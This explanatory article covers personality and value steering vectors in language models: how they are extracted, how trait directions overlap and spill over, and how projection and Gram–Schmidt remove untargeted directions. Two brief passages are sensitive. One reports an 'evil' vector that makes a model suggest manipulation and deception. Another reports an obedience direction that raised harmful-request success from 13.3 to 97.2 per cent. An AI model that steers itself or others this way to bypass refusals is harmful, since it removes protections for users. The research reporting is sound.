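# Projecting untargeted trait directions out of a personality steering vector

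## What is a personality steering vector, and why does it move other traits?

A personality steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a language model's internal state as it generates text, to make one character trait stronger or weaker. Adding a vector for Extraversion makes the model's answers more sociable, and subtracting it makes them more reserved. The method needs no extra instruction in the prompt, and it takes far less compute than retraining because the model's weights do not change.

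Steering a model towards one personality trait usually changes others too. When researchers steered two mid-sized models towards Openness, the answers also became more outgoing, more agreeable and less anxious. People who want to change only one trait have therefore tried to work out which part of the vector points along the other traits and subtract that part before using the vector. How well this can work depends on what the vector contains and on how researchers measure traits in a language model.

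### Activations and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. The list passes through a few dozen layers in order, and each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back. The values in the list at a given layer are called activations.

A model's activation at a token, also called its state, is a list of d numbers. It can be treated as a vector in d-dimensional space, so we can average activations, subtract them and measure the angles between them. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, write the state at token t as h_t. A matrix turns the final layer's state into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token. Adding a vector to h_t at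 a middle layer therefore affects the later layers and changes which words the model is likely to produce.

### The difference-of-means recipe

The usual way to find the direction for a trait is to compare averages. One collects text that shows a lot of the trait and text that shows little, runs both through the model, records the activations at some layer, and subtracts:

v = (average activation for high-trait text) − (average activation for low-trait text)

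Subtracting the activations for low-trait text from those for high-trait text cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as grammar or subject matter, and leaves whatever separates them. Bhandari and colleagues took 5,000 high and 5,000 low examples per trait from Big5-Chat, a dataset with trait labels, recorded the activations at the last token of each example, and scaled the difference to length one. They then averaged the directions across layers, giving more weight to layers that better separate high from low.

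The automated version that is now common comes from *Persona Vectors* (July 2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic. It needs only a trait's name and a one-sentence description, not a labelled dataset. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the steps. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt. Researchers then average its activations over the tokens of each answer, take the difference between the two groups, and keep the vector from the layer where it steers best. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They also used the vectors to monitor drift during a conversation and to flag training data likely to change a model's character.

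Others had steered personality before *Persona Vectors*, which gave researchers an easy way to make a vector for any trait they could describe. *PERSONA* (2026) applied the procedure to the Big Five, making ten vectors, one for each end of each trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited 53 traits in two open-weight models, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the vectors back through the training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. There are also alternatives to mean differences. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then fitted a regression from activations to trait scores. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains its vectors in sequence so that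 they interfere less with each other.

### What α does

Steering itself is one line of arithmetic:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation without steering, v is the steering vector, and α sets the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, a negative one pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged. The persona-vectors recipe adds the scaled vector at every token the model generates. Lambert describes a vector for evil that makes the advice slightly less ethical at α = 0.5, makes the model suggest manipulation and deception at 1.5, and makes it produce extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5.

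Steering strength is limited because too large an α makes the text incoherent. Bhandari and colleagues used the largest α that kept the average fluency rating from dropping below 3.5 out of 5, which gave values between 4 and 12. Frising and Balcells got gibberish when α exceeded 0.4. These values are not comparable because the two papers use vectors of different lengths and add them at different places in the model (Frising and Balcells add theirs at all layers at once).

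### Scoring a trait

Most of this work takes its traits from the Big Five, a widely used description of human personality. The traits are Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism. Psychologists identified them through factor analysis, which groups questionnaire answers that tend to rise and fall together. A person rates their agreement with statements such as "I feel little concern for others" on a five-point scale and gets an average score for each trait.

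A language model can fill in the same form, but ticked boxes reveal little about how it writes, so Bhandari and colleagues turn the items into interview questions and let the model answer in free text. A second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 1 to 5 for a trait. The judge's prompt lists what to look for (for Openness, curiosity, imagination and willingness to try new experiences) and requests a brief explanation before the number. One question is whether someone who paints all the time likes to experiment. When steered up on Openness, Llama-3-8B writes that it loves trying new techniques and adds a question about what kind of art the other person makes. When steered down, it writes that it sticks to what it knows and is "not very good at trying new things".

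The target contrast is the judged score of the target trait when the model is steered up, minus its score when the model is steered down. On a scale from 1 to 5, it cannot exceed 4. For Extraversion in Llama-3-8B, the scores were 4.5 steered up, 2.7 unsteered and 1.5 steered down, a contrast of 3.0. The same model scored 4.2 on Agreeableness unsteered, so steering up could raise that score by at most 0.8.

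These scores are rough measurements. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steer how much emphasis a model gives to different values. They found absolute ratings too coarse to detect small shifts, so they ask the judge which of two answers, steered or unsteered, puts more weight on a given value.

### Overlap

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. The overlap between two trait vectors is their cosine similarity.

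Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with Openness at (1, 0) and Extraversion at (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Pushing an activation 5 units along Openness also moves it 5 × 0.6 = 3 units along Extraversion, the untargeted trait. If Extraversion were at (0, 1), the same push would not move the activation along Extraversion, and if it were at (−0.6, 0.8), the push would move the activation 3 units backwards along it.

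Changing α doesn't change the ratio of leakage to intended movement. Doubling the push from 5 to 10 also doubles the leakage from 3 to 6. Pan and colleagues make this point for any number of directions, explaining that the angles between the vectors fix the ratio.

Some pairs of trait vectors, such as Openness and Extraversion, reach a cosine of 0.6. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are very nearly orthogonal, so this similarity is not due to chance.

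### Spillover

Unlike overlap, which is geometric, spillover is a change in behaviour, measured in an untargeted trait when one steers the target trait. The spillover ratio divides this change by the change in the target trait, so that weak and strong steering can be compared. A ratio of 0 means the other trait did not change, and a ratio of 1 means it changed as much as the target.

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) measured this for all five traits. In Llama-3-8B, the ordinary Openness vector moved Neuroticism more than Openness. Neuroticism fell by 3.5 points, while the contrast on Openness was 3.1. The paper reports results for every trait only after some treatment of the vectors, so the figures below come from the mildest treatment, which halves any overlap above a cosine of 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

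| Trait the judge rates | Steered up minus steered down on Openness | Spillover ratio (size) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (target) | +3.0 | n/a |
| Conscientiousness | +2.6 | 0.87 |
| Extraversion | +2.9 | 0.97 |
| Agreeableness | +3.3 | 1.10 |
| Neuroticism | −3.4 | 1.13 |

This vector seems to control how pleasant the model is to talk to more than its Openness. Its effect on other traits is also unusually large. In *PERSONA*, steering with the vector for "nervous" raised the "nervous" score by 83.8 points and the "careless" score by only 15.4, a ratio of 0.18, although the two traits were correlated at 0.6.

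There are two reasons for some caution about the Openness figures. First, the judge probably rated Extraversion on answers to Openness questions, about things like painting and new ideas. Whichever trait the judge is rating, the averages are multiples of a tenth whenever Openness is the target, and multiples of a ninth nearly every time Conscientiousness is. That matches the ten Openness items and nine Conscientiousness items in the standard 44-item inventory. Second, the group's 2025 paper reported an Openness contrast of only 1.2 for the same model.

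The ideal ratio may not be zero, because traits are correlated in people. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) computes the same ratio for models given a persona instead of a steering vector, and compares it with the corresponding slopes in a sample of 25,914 people. By that standard, a model's traits could be too weakly coupled as well as too strongly coupled.

### Where the extra movement comes from

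Part of the reason a steering vector moves other traits is the texts used to build it. A difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of texts, and text written to show one trait often shows another. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plots its training examples for warmth and sycophancy and finds almost none that are warm without being sycophantic, even though each example was meant to capture only one of the two. Averaging can't separate traits that always appear together in the examples. The painting answers above have the same problem. The low-Openness reply is unadventurous but also unsure of itself, which a judge could fairly count towards Neuroticism.

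Some of the movement in other traits may also come from the scoring. Bhandari and colleagues' published judge prompt lists "positive affect" as a sign of Extraversion and "negative affect" as a sign of Neuroticism. A vector that only made the model more cheerful would therefore raise the Extraversion score and lower the Neuroticism score.

A popular explanation for why steering one trait moves others is that models learn the correlations between traits in the people who wrote the training data. This explanation has limited support. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used human trait correlations to predict which traits would move together after fine-tuning, and its predictions correlated with the outcome at only 0.32. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment changed the model's weights and didn't use steering vectors.

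A steering vector can also move other traits through the way the model processes it after it is added. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about fifty behaviours in each of three models and had a judge score 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. Random directions barely moved the scores, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the side effects. Many of the effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot account for this asymmetry, and cosine-type measures explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects.

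### The proposed remedy

If the Openness vector leans towards Extraversion, one can subtract its component along Extraversion and steer with the remainder, which is orthogonal to Extraversion. The same can be done for several traits, one at a time or all together, and affine concept erasure methods apply a similar idea to the activations themselves. The subtraction takes a few lines of linear algebra and no training. It works perfectly in the two-dimensional example, where the geometry of the vectors alone determines how the traits move. In a real model, it is less clear how much less the other traits will move. It is also unclear how much of the intended effect will be lost, since some of what Openness shares with Extraversion may be part of what makes an answer sound open. A third question is what coupling survives once the overlap is zero. Some clearly can, since *Behavioral Steering in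 a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports steering vectors that still moved one another's behaviours even though their largest overlap was 0.086.

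## How much do the vectors for different traits and values overlap?

Subtracting one trait's direction from another trait's vector only matters if the two overlap, and researchers disagree about how much personality vectors overlap. In 2025 Bhandari and colleagues measured large overlaps among the Big Five. In their 2026 follow-up, they started from the hypothesis that the five directions are independent and found that they are not. *PERSONA*, published the same month as the follow-up, describes its vectors as "approximately orthogonal", and a paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop also reports near-independence for the Big Five. Much of this disagreement comes from how each group summarises its numbers.

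### The Big Five matrix

An appendix to the 2025 paper by Bhandari and colleagues gives the cosine similarity for every pair of traits:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1 | 0.334 | 0.682 | 0.373 | −0.479 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.334 | −0.411 |
| Extraversion | 0.682 | 0.036 | 1 | 0.246 | −0.456 |
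| Agreeableness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.246 | 1 | −0.554 |
| Neuroticism | −0.479 | −0.411 | −0.456 | −0.554 | 1 |

Openness and Extraversion overlap the most, with a cosine of 0.682, or an angle of 47 degrees. The square of the cosine shows that 47 per cent of either vector's squared length lies along the other. Agreeableness and Neuroticism point partly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.554. Conscientiousness and Extraversion are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.036.

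The authors do not name the model used for this matrix. They rescale the activations separately for each trait before taking the difference of means. A different scaling, or a single layer instead of their average over layers, would give somewhat different angles.

A cosine compares only two vectors at a time, so Bhandari and colleagues used principal component analysis to test whether the five vectors together lie mostly in fewer than five dimensions. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In four models, the first three components accounted for between 93.4 per cent (Qwen-14B) and 96.4 per cent (Ministral-8B) of the variance among the five vectors. The first component alone accounted for 50 to 56 per cent.

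Those percentages are less extreme than they sound, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average vector first, which leaves at most four dimensions for five vectors. Five orthogonal vectors of equal length would then have a quarter of their variance in each dimension, so three components would explain 75 per cent of it. Only the difference between 75 and about 95 per cent is evidence of crowding.

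Independent control of all five traits depends partly on the small share of variance outside the three leading components. A three-dimensional space has room for only three mutually orthogonal directions, so five vectors lying entirely within one could not all be made orthogonal unless some were reduced to zero. Bhandari and colleagues' steering method, however, projects each trait vector onto the leading components and discards the rest as noise.

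### The vectors in *PERSONA*

In *PERSONA*, the vectors for the two ends of a trait have strongly negative cosines. The way the vectors are made almost guarantees this. For example, the prompt that suppresses "consistent", the low end of Openness, asks for innovative and unconventional answers, which is close to what a prompt for "inventive" would ask for.

Cosines between ends of different traits are more informative, and several are large. The cosine is 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable", −0.714 between "calm" and "careless", and 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless". The first two are larger in absolute value than any overlap in Bhandari and colleagues' matrix, so "approximately orthogonal" describes only some pairs in *PERSONA*.

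The researchers offer a behavioural experiment as evidence that the vectors are nonetheless independent. They kept the "outgoing" vector at a strength of 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. At the best layer, the Agreeableness score ranged from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while Extraversion moved only from 84.2 to 86.1. They got much the same result at four neighbouring layers, and calculated that the "compassionate" vector changed Agreeableness about nine times as much as it changed Extraversion.

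This shows that one pair of traits is fairly independent, but that pair is not one of those with a large cosine. Spillover would also be hard to detect, because Extraversion started at 85 with "outgoing" at full strength and could rise by only 15 points.

The authors also argue that overlap does little harm if its effects are predictable. They added "inventive" and "nervous" together and measured the "careless" score. It rose from 2.8 to 11.2, an increase of 8.4, which is exactly the sum of the increases the two vectors produced separately (0.7 and 7.7). Predictable spillover is easier to correct, but it still changes a trait that the steering wasn't meant to change. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) takes no position on whether single-trait vectors are good building blocks. It extracts a vector for each combination of traits directly, then measures how much of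 that vector the single-trait vectors account for.

### Effective rank

The workshop paper, *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, compared three lists of traits in three families of models. Vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, another personality questionnaire, had an effective rank of 97 to 99 per cent. Vectors for an ad hoc list of traits had 85 per cent. The authors conclude that independence depends mostly on how well someone designed the list, and much less on the model. (They also found that making the vectors orthogonal hardly changed behaviour.)

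Effective rank measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over the dimensions available to it. The usual calculation starts by placing the n vectors side by side in a matrix and finding its singular values s₁ to sₙ, which measure how far the set extends along each of n perpendicular axes. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁ to pₙ, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

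The result is n if all the shares are equal and 1 if one axis has everything. Dividing by n turns the result into a percentage.

The two vectors from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), have a cosine of 0.6. Their singular values are √1.6 and √0.4, or 1.26 and 0.63, so their shares of the total are two thirds and one third. The formula gives 1.89, which is 94 per cent of the maximum of 2, so two vectors that overlap heavily can get a score almost as high as two orthogonal ones.

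Some researchers use the eigenvalues of the cosine matrix instead. For vectors of length one, these are the squares of the singular values, here 1.6 and 0.4. Squaring makes the shares less equal, so the score falls to 82 per cent. The choice of formula matters even more for five vectors:

| Five vectors of length one | Largest cosine (size) | Effective rank from singular values | Effective rank from eigenvalues |
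|---|---|---|---|
| All orthogonal | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One pair at 0.6, all others orthogonal | 0.6 | 98% | 93% |
| Every pair at 0.3 | 0.3 | 97% | 86% |
| The Big Five matrix above | 0.682 | 92% | 73% |

An effective rank calculated from singular values can be 98 per cent of its maximum even when one pair of traits has a cosine of 0.6. With the stricter eigenvalue formula, a set of five traits could still score 97 per cent and include a pair with a cosine of nearly 0.4. Effective rank averages over the whole set, but someone steering Openness needs to know how much its vector overlaps with the one for Extraversion.

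The table also shows that the same vectors can look nearly independent or nearly three-dimensional, depending on the measure. Bhandari and colleagues' matrix has an effective rank of 92 per cent by one formula, yet three principal components carry about 93 per cent of the five vectors' variance. Their results probably still differ somewhat from the workshop paper's, because its Big Five vectors score above 92 per cent whichever formula produced the figure. The two groups could show how large the difference is by publishing their cosine matrices for the same model and layer.

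### Schwartz's circle of values

There is a theory that predicts what the angles between vectors should be for human values, but not for personality traits. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) support each other, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors for these values form the same circle.

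Their version has 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, so the predicted cosine for two values k steps apart is cos(k × 18°). That is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. For each value, they used 200 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair expressing the value and the other neutral, and extracted a vector with each of seven steering methods. They then ranked all 190 pairs of values by measured cosine and by predicted cosine, and correlated the two rankings.

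Before computing the cosines, they subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one. Answers that express any value probably differ from neutral answers in some common way, which would make all 20 vectors overlap. Subtracting the average removes this common part, so the results show which values are closer together than others, but not how much the original vectors overlapped.

These are the rank correlations for some of the methods in Qwen3.5-9B, before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant:

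| Source of the vectors | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations without a steering method | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Sparse Activation Steering | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Optimisation on the model's output (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Optimisation on preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |

Sparse Activation Steering also contrasts two sets of answers, but it first breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The two optimisation methods search for a vector that makes the model prefer the right answers.

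Vectors that come from contrasting activations partly reproduce the circle. Their rank correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The paper's p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the evidence because it treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, although each vector appears in 19 of them. Results from other models and checks are more persuasive. With difference-of-means vectors, the correlation was 0.20 in Falcon-7B, 0.32 in Mistral-7B and 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it rose with model size within the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families. Contrast-based vectors also grouped values as expected in a test using Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into two broad families.

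The circle also appears in the model's behaviour. The researchers steered the model towards each value and measured how often it then chose answers that fit each of the other 19. They subtracted the effects of some vectors being stronger overall and some values being easier to move. With the contrast-based methods, the remaining effects followed the theory, so compatible values rose and opposed values fell. The optimised vectors steered their own targets about as well, but their effects on other values followed the circle much less closely.

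This complicates the case for projection. If people who care more about universalism usually care more about benevolence too, part of the overlap between the two vectors reflects what the values mean. Removing that part would give finer control but produce a pattern of values less like a person's.

### The shared and distinct parts of one value

A vector also depends on how researchers get the model to express the value. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, built two vectors for each of ten Schwartz values, using 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots. The "intrinsic" vector comes from answers the model gave without a system prompt, and the "prompted" vector comes from answers it gave when a system prompt told it to hold the value. For both, GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that did not, and the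 vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

The two vectors for a value had a positive cosine but were not identical. Han and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which also produces the singular values above, to separate what the vectors share from what distinguishes them. If two vectors have equal length and a positive cosine, the main axis runs halfway between them. The other axis is perpendicular to it, and the two vectors have equal and opposite components along that second axis.

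The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example sum to (1.6, 0.8), which gives a shared axis of (0.894, 0.447) after scaling to length one. Each vector has a component of 0.894 along this axis and 0.447 or −0.447 along the perpendicular one. Squaring these components shows that 80 per cent of each vector's squared length is shared and 20 per cent is distinct. In general, the shared portion is (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine between the two vectors.

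Han and colleagues found Schwartz's circle of values in the shared axes. When they reduced the ten shared axes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to two dimensions, which kept 72.5 per cent of the variance, the values fell into groups that matched the four broad domains of Schwartz's theory. They found no circle when they analysed the difference axes in the same way. A value's meaning therefore seems to lie in what the two ways of eliciting it have in common.

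They also used ordinary projection to remove one vector's direction from the other. On a six-point questionnaire in five languages, the intrinsic vector raised scores by an average of 1.74 points, but by only 0.47 after they removed the prompted direction from it. Removing the intrinsic direction from the prompted vector reduced its effect much less, from 2.21 to 1.62. When the model answered in free text and a judge scored the answers, each vector lost about half its effect after the other's direction was removed. The prompted vector evidently contains something useful for filling in questionnaires that the intrinsic vector lacks.

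### Where the overlap comes from

Vectors for different traits could overlap because the same texts express both traits, because all the traits partly share a good-bad axis, because the prompts used to elicit them share irrelevant features, or because the traits tend to occur together in people. These explanations can all be true at once, but each leads to some predictions that the others don't.

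The matrix gives some support to a good-versus-bad axis. Neuroticism is the only Big Five trait whose high end sounds undesirable. Reversing it to measure emotional stability makes all ten cosines positive, with an average of 0.39. The examples in Bhandari and colleagues' paper fit this reading. When they steered Llama-3-8B towards low Conscientiousness and asked about an essay, the model put off the work, but it also called essays stupid, complained that its brain hurt and predicted it would fail. When steered towards low Agreeableness, it reacted angrily to a friend who arrived late. Both replies are unpleasant in ways that go beyond the target trait.

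But a single axis cannot explain the whole matrix. Emotional stability has a cosine of 0.411 with Conscientiousness and 0.456 with Extraversion. If all the overlap came from one shared axis, Conscientiousness and Extraversion would have a cosine of at least 0.411 × 0.456, or 0.19, but their actual cosine is 0.036. *PERSONA* reports a clearer exception, a cosine of 0.635 between "outgoing", which sounds like a virtue, and "careless", which sounds like a fault. A better test would be to build a vector from pleasant and unpleasant text that expresses no particular trait, and measure its overlap with each of the five trait vectors.

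*PERSONA* attributes its large cosines to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable, but does not test this. The overlap may also come from the paper's own trait descriptions. It describes a careless person as spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation, which could easily describe an outgoing person too. If a strong language model writes the contrastive prompts from that description, the prompts may introduce the overlap, whatever the model under study learned in training. Writing several independent descriptions of each trait and comparing the resulting cosines would help to separate the two explanations.

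Abootorabi and colleagues checked this for values by extracting the vectors again from new examples, and again after paraphrasing every question and answer. Contrast-based vectors still showed the circle and optimised ones still did not, so the particular wording is unlikely to be responsible. However, the correlations weakened when the researchers favoured examples that annotators had labelled with only one value. Texts that express several values may therefore contribute to the overlap, although the correlation also fell for activations without a steering method.

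Han and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that prompts can add overlap. For each value, they subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one, leaving whatever the system prompt had added. The ten differences had an average cosine of 0.476 with each other, though they would have had little in common if prompts added only something specific to each value. Steering along the average difference made the models much more obedient. With prompts that encouraged harmful answers, the share of harmful AdvBench requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 13.3 to 97.2 per cent. Part of each prompted vector apparently represents following the system prompt rather than the value.

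This problem may be smaller with the standard persona-vector recipe, because both sides of its contrast include an instruction, so the effect of obedience should largely cancel out. It would not cancel out for a trait such as self-interest if the model readily obeys the instruction to suppress the trait but resists the instruction to show it.

The remaining possible explanation is that the vectors overlap because the traits are correlated in people. Bhandari and colleagues note that Openness and Extraversion, the two traits with the largest overlap in their matrix, are also correlated in psychological studies. They do not compare the other nine pairs with human data. That comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who score high on Neuroticism also tend to score lower on the other four traits, which a good-versus-bad axis would predict too. Psychologists debate how much of that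 pattern comes from people describing themselves favourably. Schwartz's circle is better evidence of human structure because it predicts more than one axis, and a general preference for good things over bad could not by itself put self-direction opposite conformity.

### The same trait under different personas

Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model acts as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted them again after prompting the model to play other characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the character, and the more two vectors differed, the more their steering effects differed.

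A table of overlaps therefore describes a model in one role. If the Openness and Extraversion vectors both change when the model plays a stern tutor, the angle between them may change too, and subtracting the Extraversion direction measured in the assistant role could remove too much or too little. In the value experiment, the fall from 0.46 in the base version of one model to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version shows that training can also change how vectors relate. Anyone cleaning a vector would do better to measure the overlap in the model, layer and role where they will use it.

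## How is an untargeted direction projected out?

Orthogonal projection subtracts the part of a steering vector that lies along an untargeted direction, leaving a cleaned vector at right angles to that direction. The calculation needs only dot products, so the cosines in the Big Five matrix are enough to find its effect on each trait vector. The numbers below are calculated from that matrix. They are not experimental results and don't measure changes in behaviour.

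### Removing one direction

Let v be the steering vector for the target trait and u the untargeted direction, scaled to length one. The aim is to subtract just enough of u to make the remainder orthogonal to it. If t is the amount to subtract, then

(v − tu)·u = 0

Since u·u = 1, this gives t = v·u, and the cleaned vector is

v' = v − (v·u)u

In the two-dimensional example, Openness was at (1, 0) and Extraversion at (0.6, 0.8), with a dot product of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48). The dot product of that vector with Extraversion is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0.

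The formula fails if u does not have length one. If u has length 2, the formula subtracts four times as much as it should, and the resulting vector pushes the activation along the untargeted trait in the opposite direction from the original vector. Dividing the dot product by u·u prevents this.

Adding αv' to an activation leaves the activation's component along u unchanged at that layer. Directional ablation deletes that component from the activation, including any part present without steering. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) removed the component along the direction for refusing requests from the steering vector instead, because they wanted to isolate what steering added along that direction without suppressing refusal throughout the model.

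Retention, the cosine between the cleaned vector and the original, depends only on the overlap c between v and u. If v has length one, the cleaned vector has length √(1 − c²), and its cosine with v is the same number:

retention = √(1 − c²)

Openness and Extraversion have a cosine of 0.682, so removing Extraversion from Openness leaves a retention of √(1 − 0.465), or 0.73. The cleaned vector points 43 degrees away from the original. Smaller overlaps reduce retention much less. Removing Conscientiousness, which has a cosine of 0.334 with Openness, leaves 0.94. Retention is never negative, so a correct projection cannot reverse a steering vector.

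Removing one direction also changes the overlap with all the others, sometimes for the worse:

| Cosine with the Openness vector | Before removing Extraversion | After removing Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.68 | 0 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | −0.48 | −0.23 |

Subtracting the Extraversion component also removes much of the vector's overlap with Neuroticism, because the Extraversion and Neuroticism directions overlap. It barely changes the vector's Conscientiousness component, because Conscientiousness is almost orthogonal to Extraversion. The subtraction shortens the vector, so that component makes up a larger share of it.

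### Removing several directions

To remove several directions at once, one first needs an orthonormal basis for them, meaning a set of vectors of length one that are mutually orthogonal and span the same space. If Q is the matrix with these basis vectors as its columns, the cleaned vector is

v' = v − QQᵀv = (I − QQᵀ)v

Here Qᵀv lists the components of v along each basis vector, and QQᵀv adds those components back up into the part to subtract.

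Take Extraversion (E) and Neuroticism (N), which have a cosine of −0.456. The first basis vector can be E itself. For the second, subtract from N its component along E, which gives N + 0.456E, and divide by its length, 0.890. Openness (O) has a component of 0.682 along the first basis vector and −0.189 along the second. Subtracting both components and collecting terms gives

v' = O − 0.585E + 0.212N

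This vector is orthogonal to both E and N and has a retention of 0.71. Both coefficients are smaller in size than the original cosines, 0.682 and −0.479, because Extraversion and Neuroticism account for some of the same portion of Openness.

The same answer comes from a formula that uses the untargeted vectors directly. If they are the columns of U, then v' = v − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀv. This is ordinary linear regression. It predicts the Openness vector as well as possible from the others and keeps the residual. With all four other traits, the result is

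v' = O − 0.266C − 0.637E − 0.121A + 0.012N

where C is Conscientiousness and A is Agreeableness. The retention is 0.65. Most of the loss comes from Extraversion, which on its own brings retention down to 0.73. Adding Conscientiousness lowers it to 0.66 and adding Agreeableness to 0.65, while Neuroticism makes almost no further difference. Although Neuroticism has the second-largest overlap with Openness, nearly all of that overlap runs through the other three traits.

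The inverse of the Gram matrix gives the retention for every trait. The Gram matrix G contains all the dot products between the original vectors, so for vectors of length one it is simply the cosine matrix. After removing all the other traits, trait i has a retention of 1/√((G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ):

| Trait | Retention after removing the other four |
|---|---|
| Openness | 0.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.83 |
| Extraversion | 0.66 |
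| Agreeableness | 0.81 |
| Neuroticism | 0.72 |

### Subtracting each projection separately

A tempting shortcut is to apply the one-direction formula to each untargeted trait and subtract all the results from the original vector. This works only if the untargeted vectors are already orthogonal to each other. For Extraversion and Neuroticism, it gives

v' = O − 0.682E + 0.479N

This vector's dot products with E and N should both be zero, but they are −0.22 and +0.31 because the shortcut twice subtracts the portion that E and N share. Dividing by the vector's length, 0.78, gives cosines of −0.28 and +0.40. The original Openness vector had a cosine of −0.48 with Neuroticism, so the correction has mostly replaced a negative overlap with a positive one.

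With all four traits, the shortcut fails badly. The resulting vector has hardly any Openness left, since its cosine with the original Openness vector is only 0.06. Its cosine is +0.69 with Neuroticism and −0.57 with Agreeableness.

A milder version of the error updates the vector after each subtraction but still uses the raw untargeted directions. Removing E and then N makes the vector orthogonal to N, but the second subtraction leaves it with a dot product of −0.08 with E. Repeating the two steps shrinks this error by a factor of about five each round, so enough passes would reach the right answer, but building Q takes only one pass. A quick way to check any cleaning code is to print the dot products between the cleaned vector and every direction the code was supposed to remove.

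### Sequential orthogonalisation

So far only one vector has changed. Researchers who want to steer any of the five traits often clean the whole set together, and Gram–Schmidt is the best-known way to do so. It keeps the first vector as it is, makes the second orthogonal to the first, makes the third orthogonal to both, and so on:

eⱼ = dⱼ − Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ (dⱼ·eᵢ)eᵢ, scaled to length one

Here dⱼ is the original vector for trait j, and each eᵢ is a vector that has already been processed. Because the processed vectors are orthonormal, subtracting their projections separately gives the correct result.

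The order matters a great deal. Whatever two traits share goes to the one that comes first:

| Trait | Retention in the order O, C, E, A, N | Retention in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Neuroticism | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The five retentions multiply to 0.43 in both orders, and would in any other, because the square of their product equals the determinant of the Gram matrix. Reordering the traits can therefore only shift the loss between them. If only one target matters, putting it last removes every other trait from it, while putting it first leaves it unchanged.

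In their 2026 follow-up, Bhandari and colleagues report retentions from −1.00 to 0.63 for this method in Llama-3-8B, and they say the order in which the vectors are processed destroys the meaning of the traits. But order cannot explain a retention of −1.00, which means that a vector came out exactly reversed. The more likely cause is their use of QR decomposition, a standard matrix routine that produces the same vectors as Gram–Schmidt except that some may have the wrong sign. Multiplying any reversed vector by −1 would fix this.

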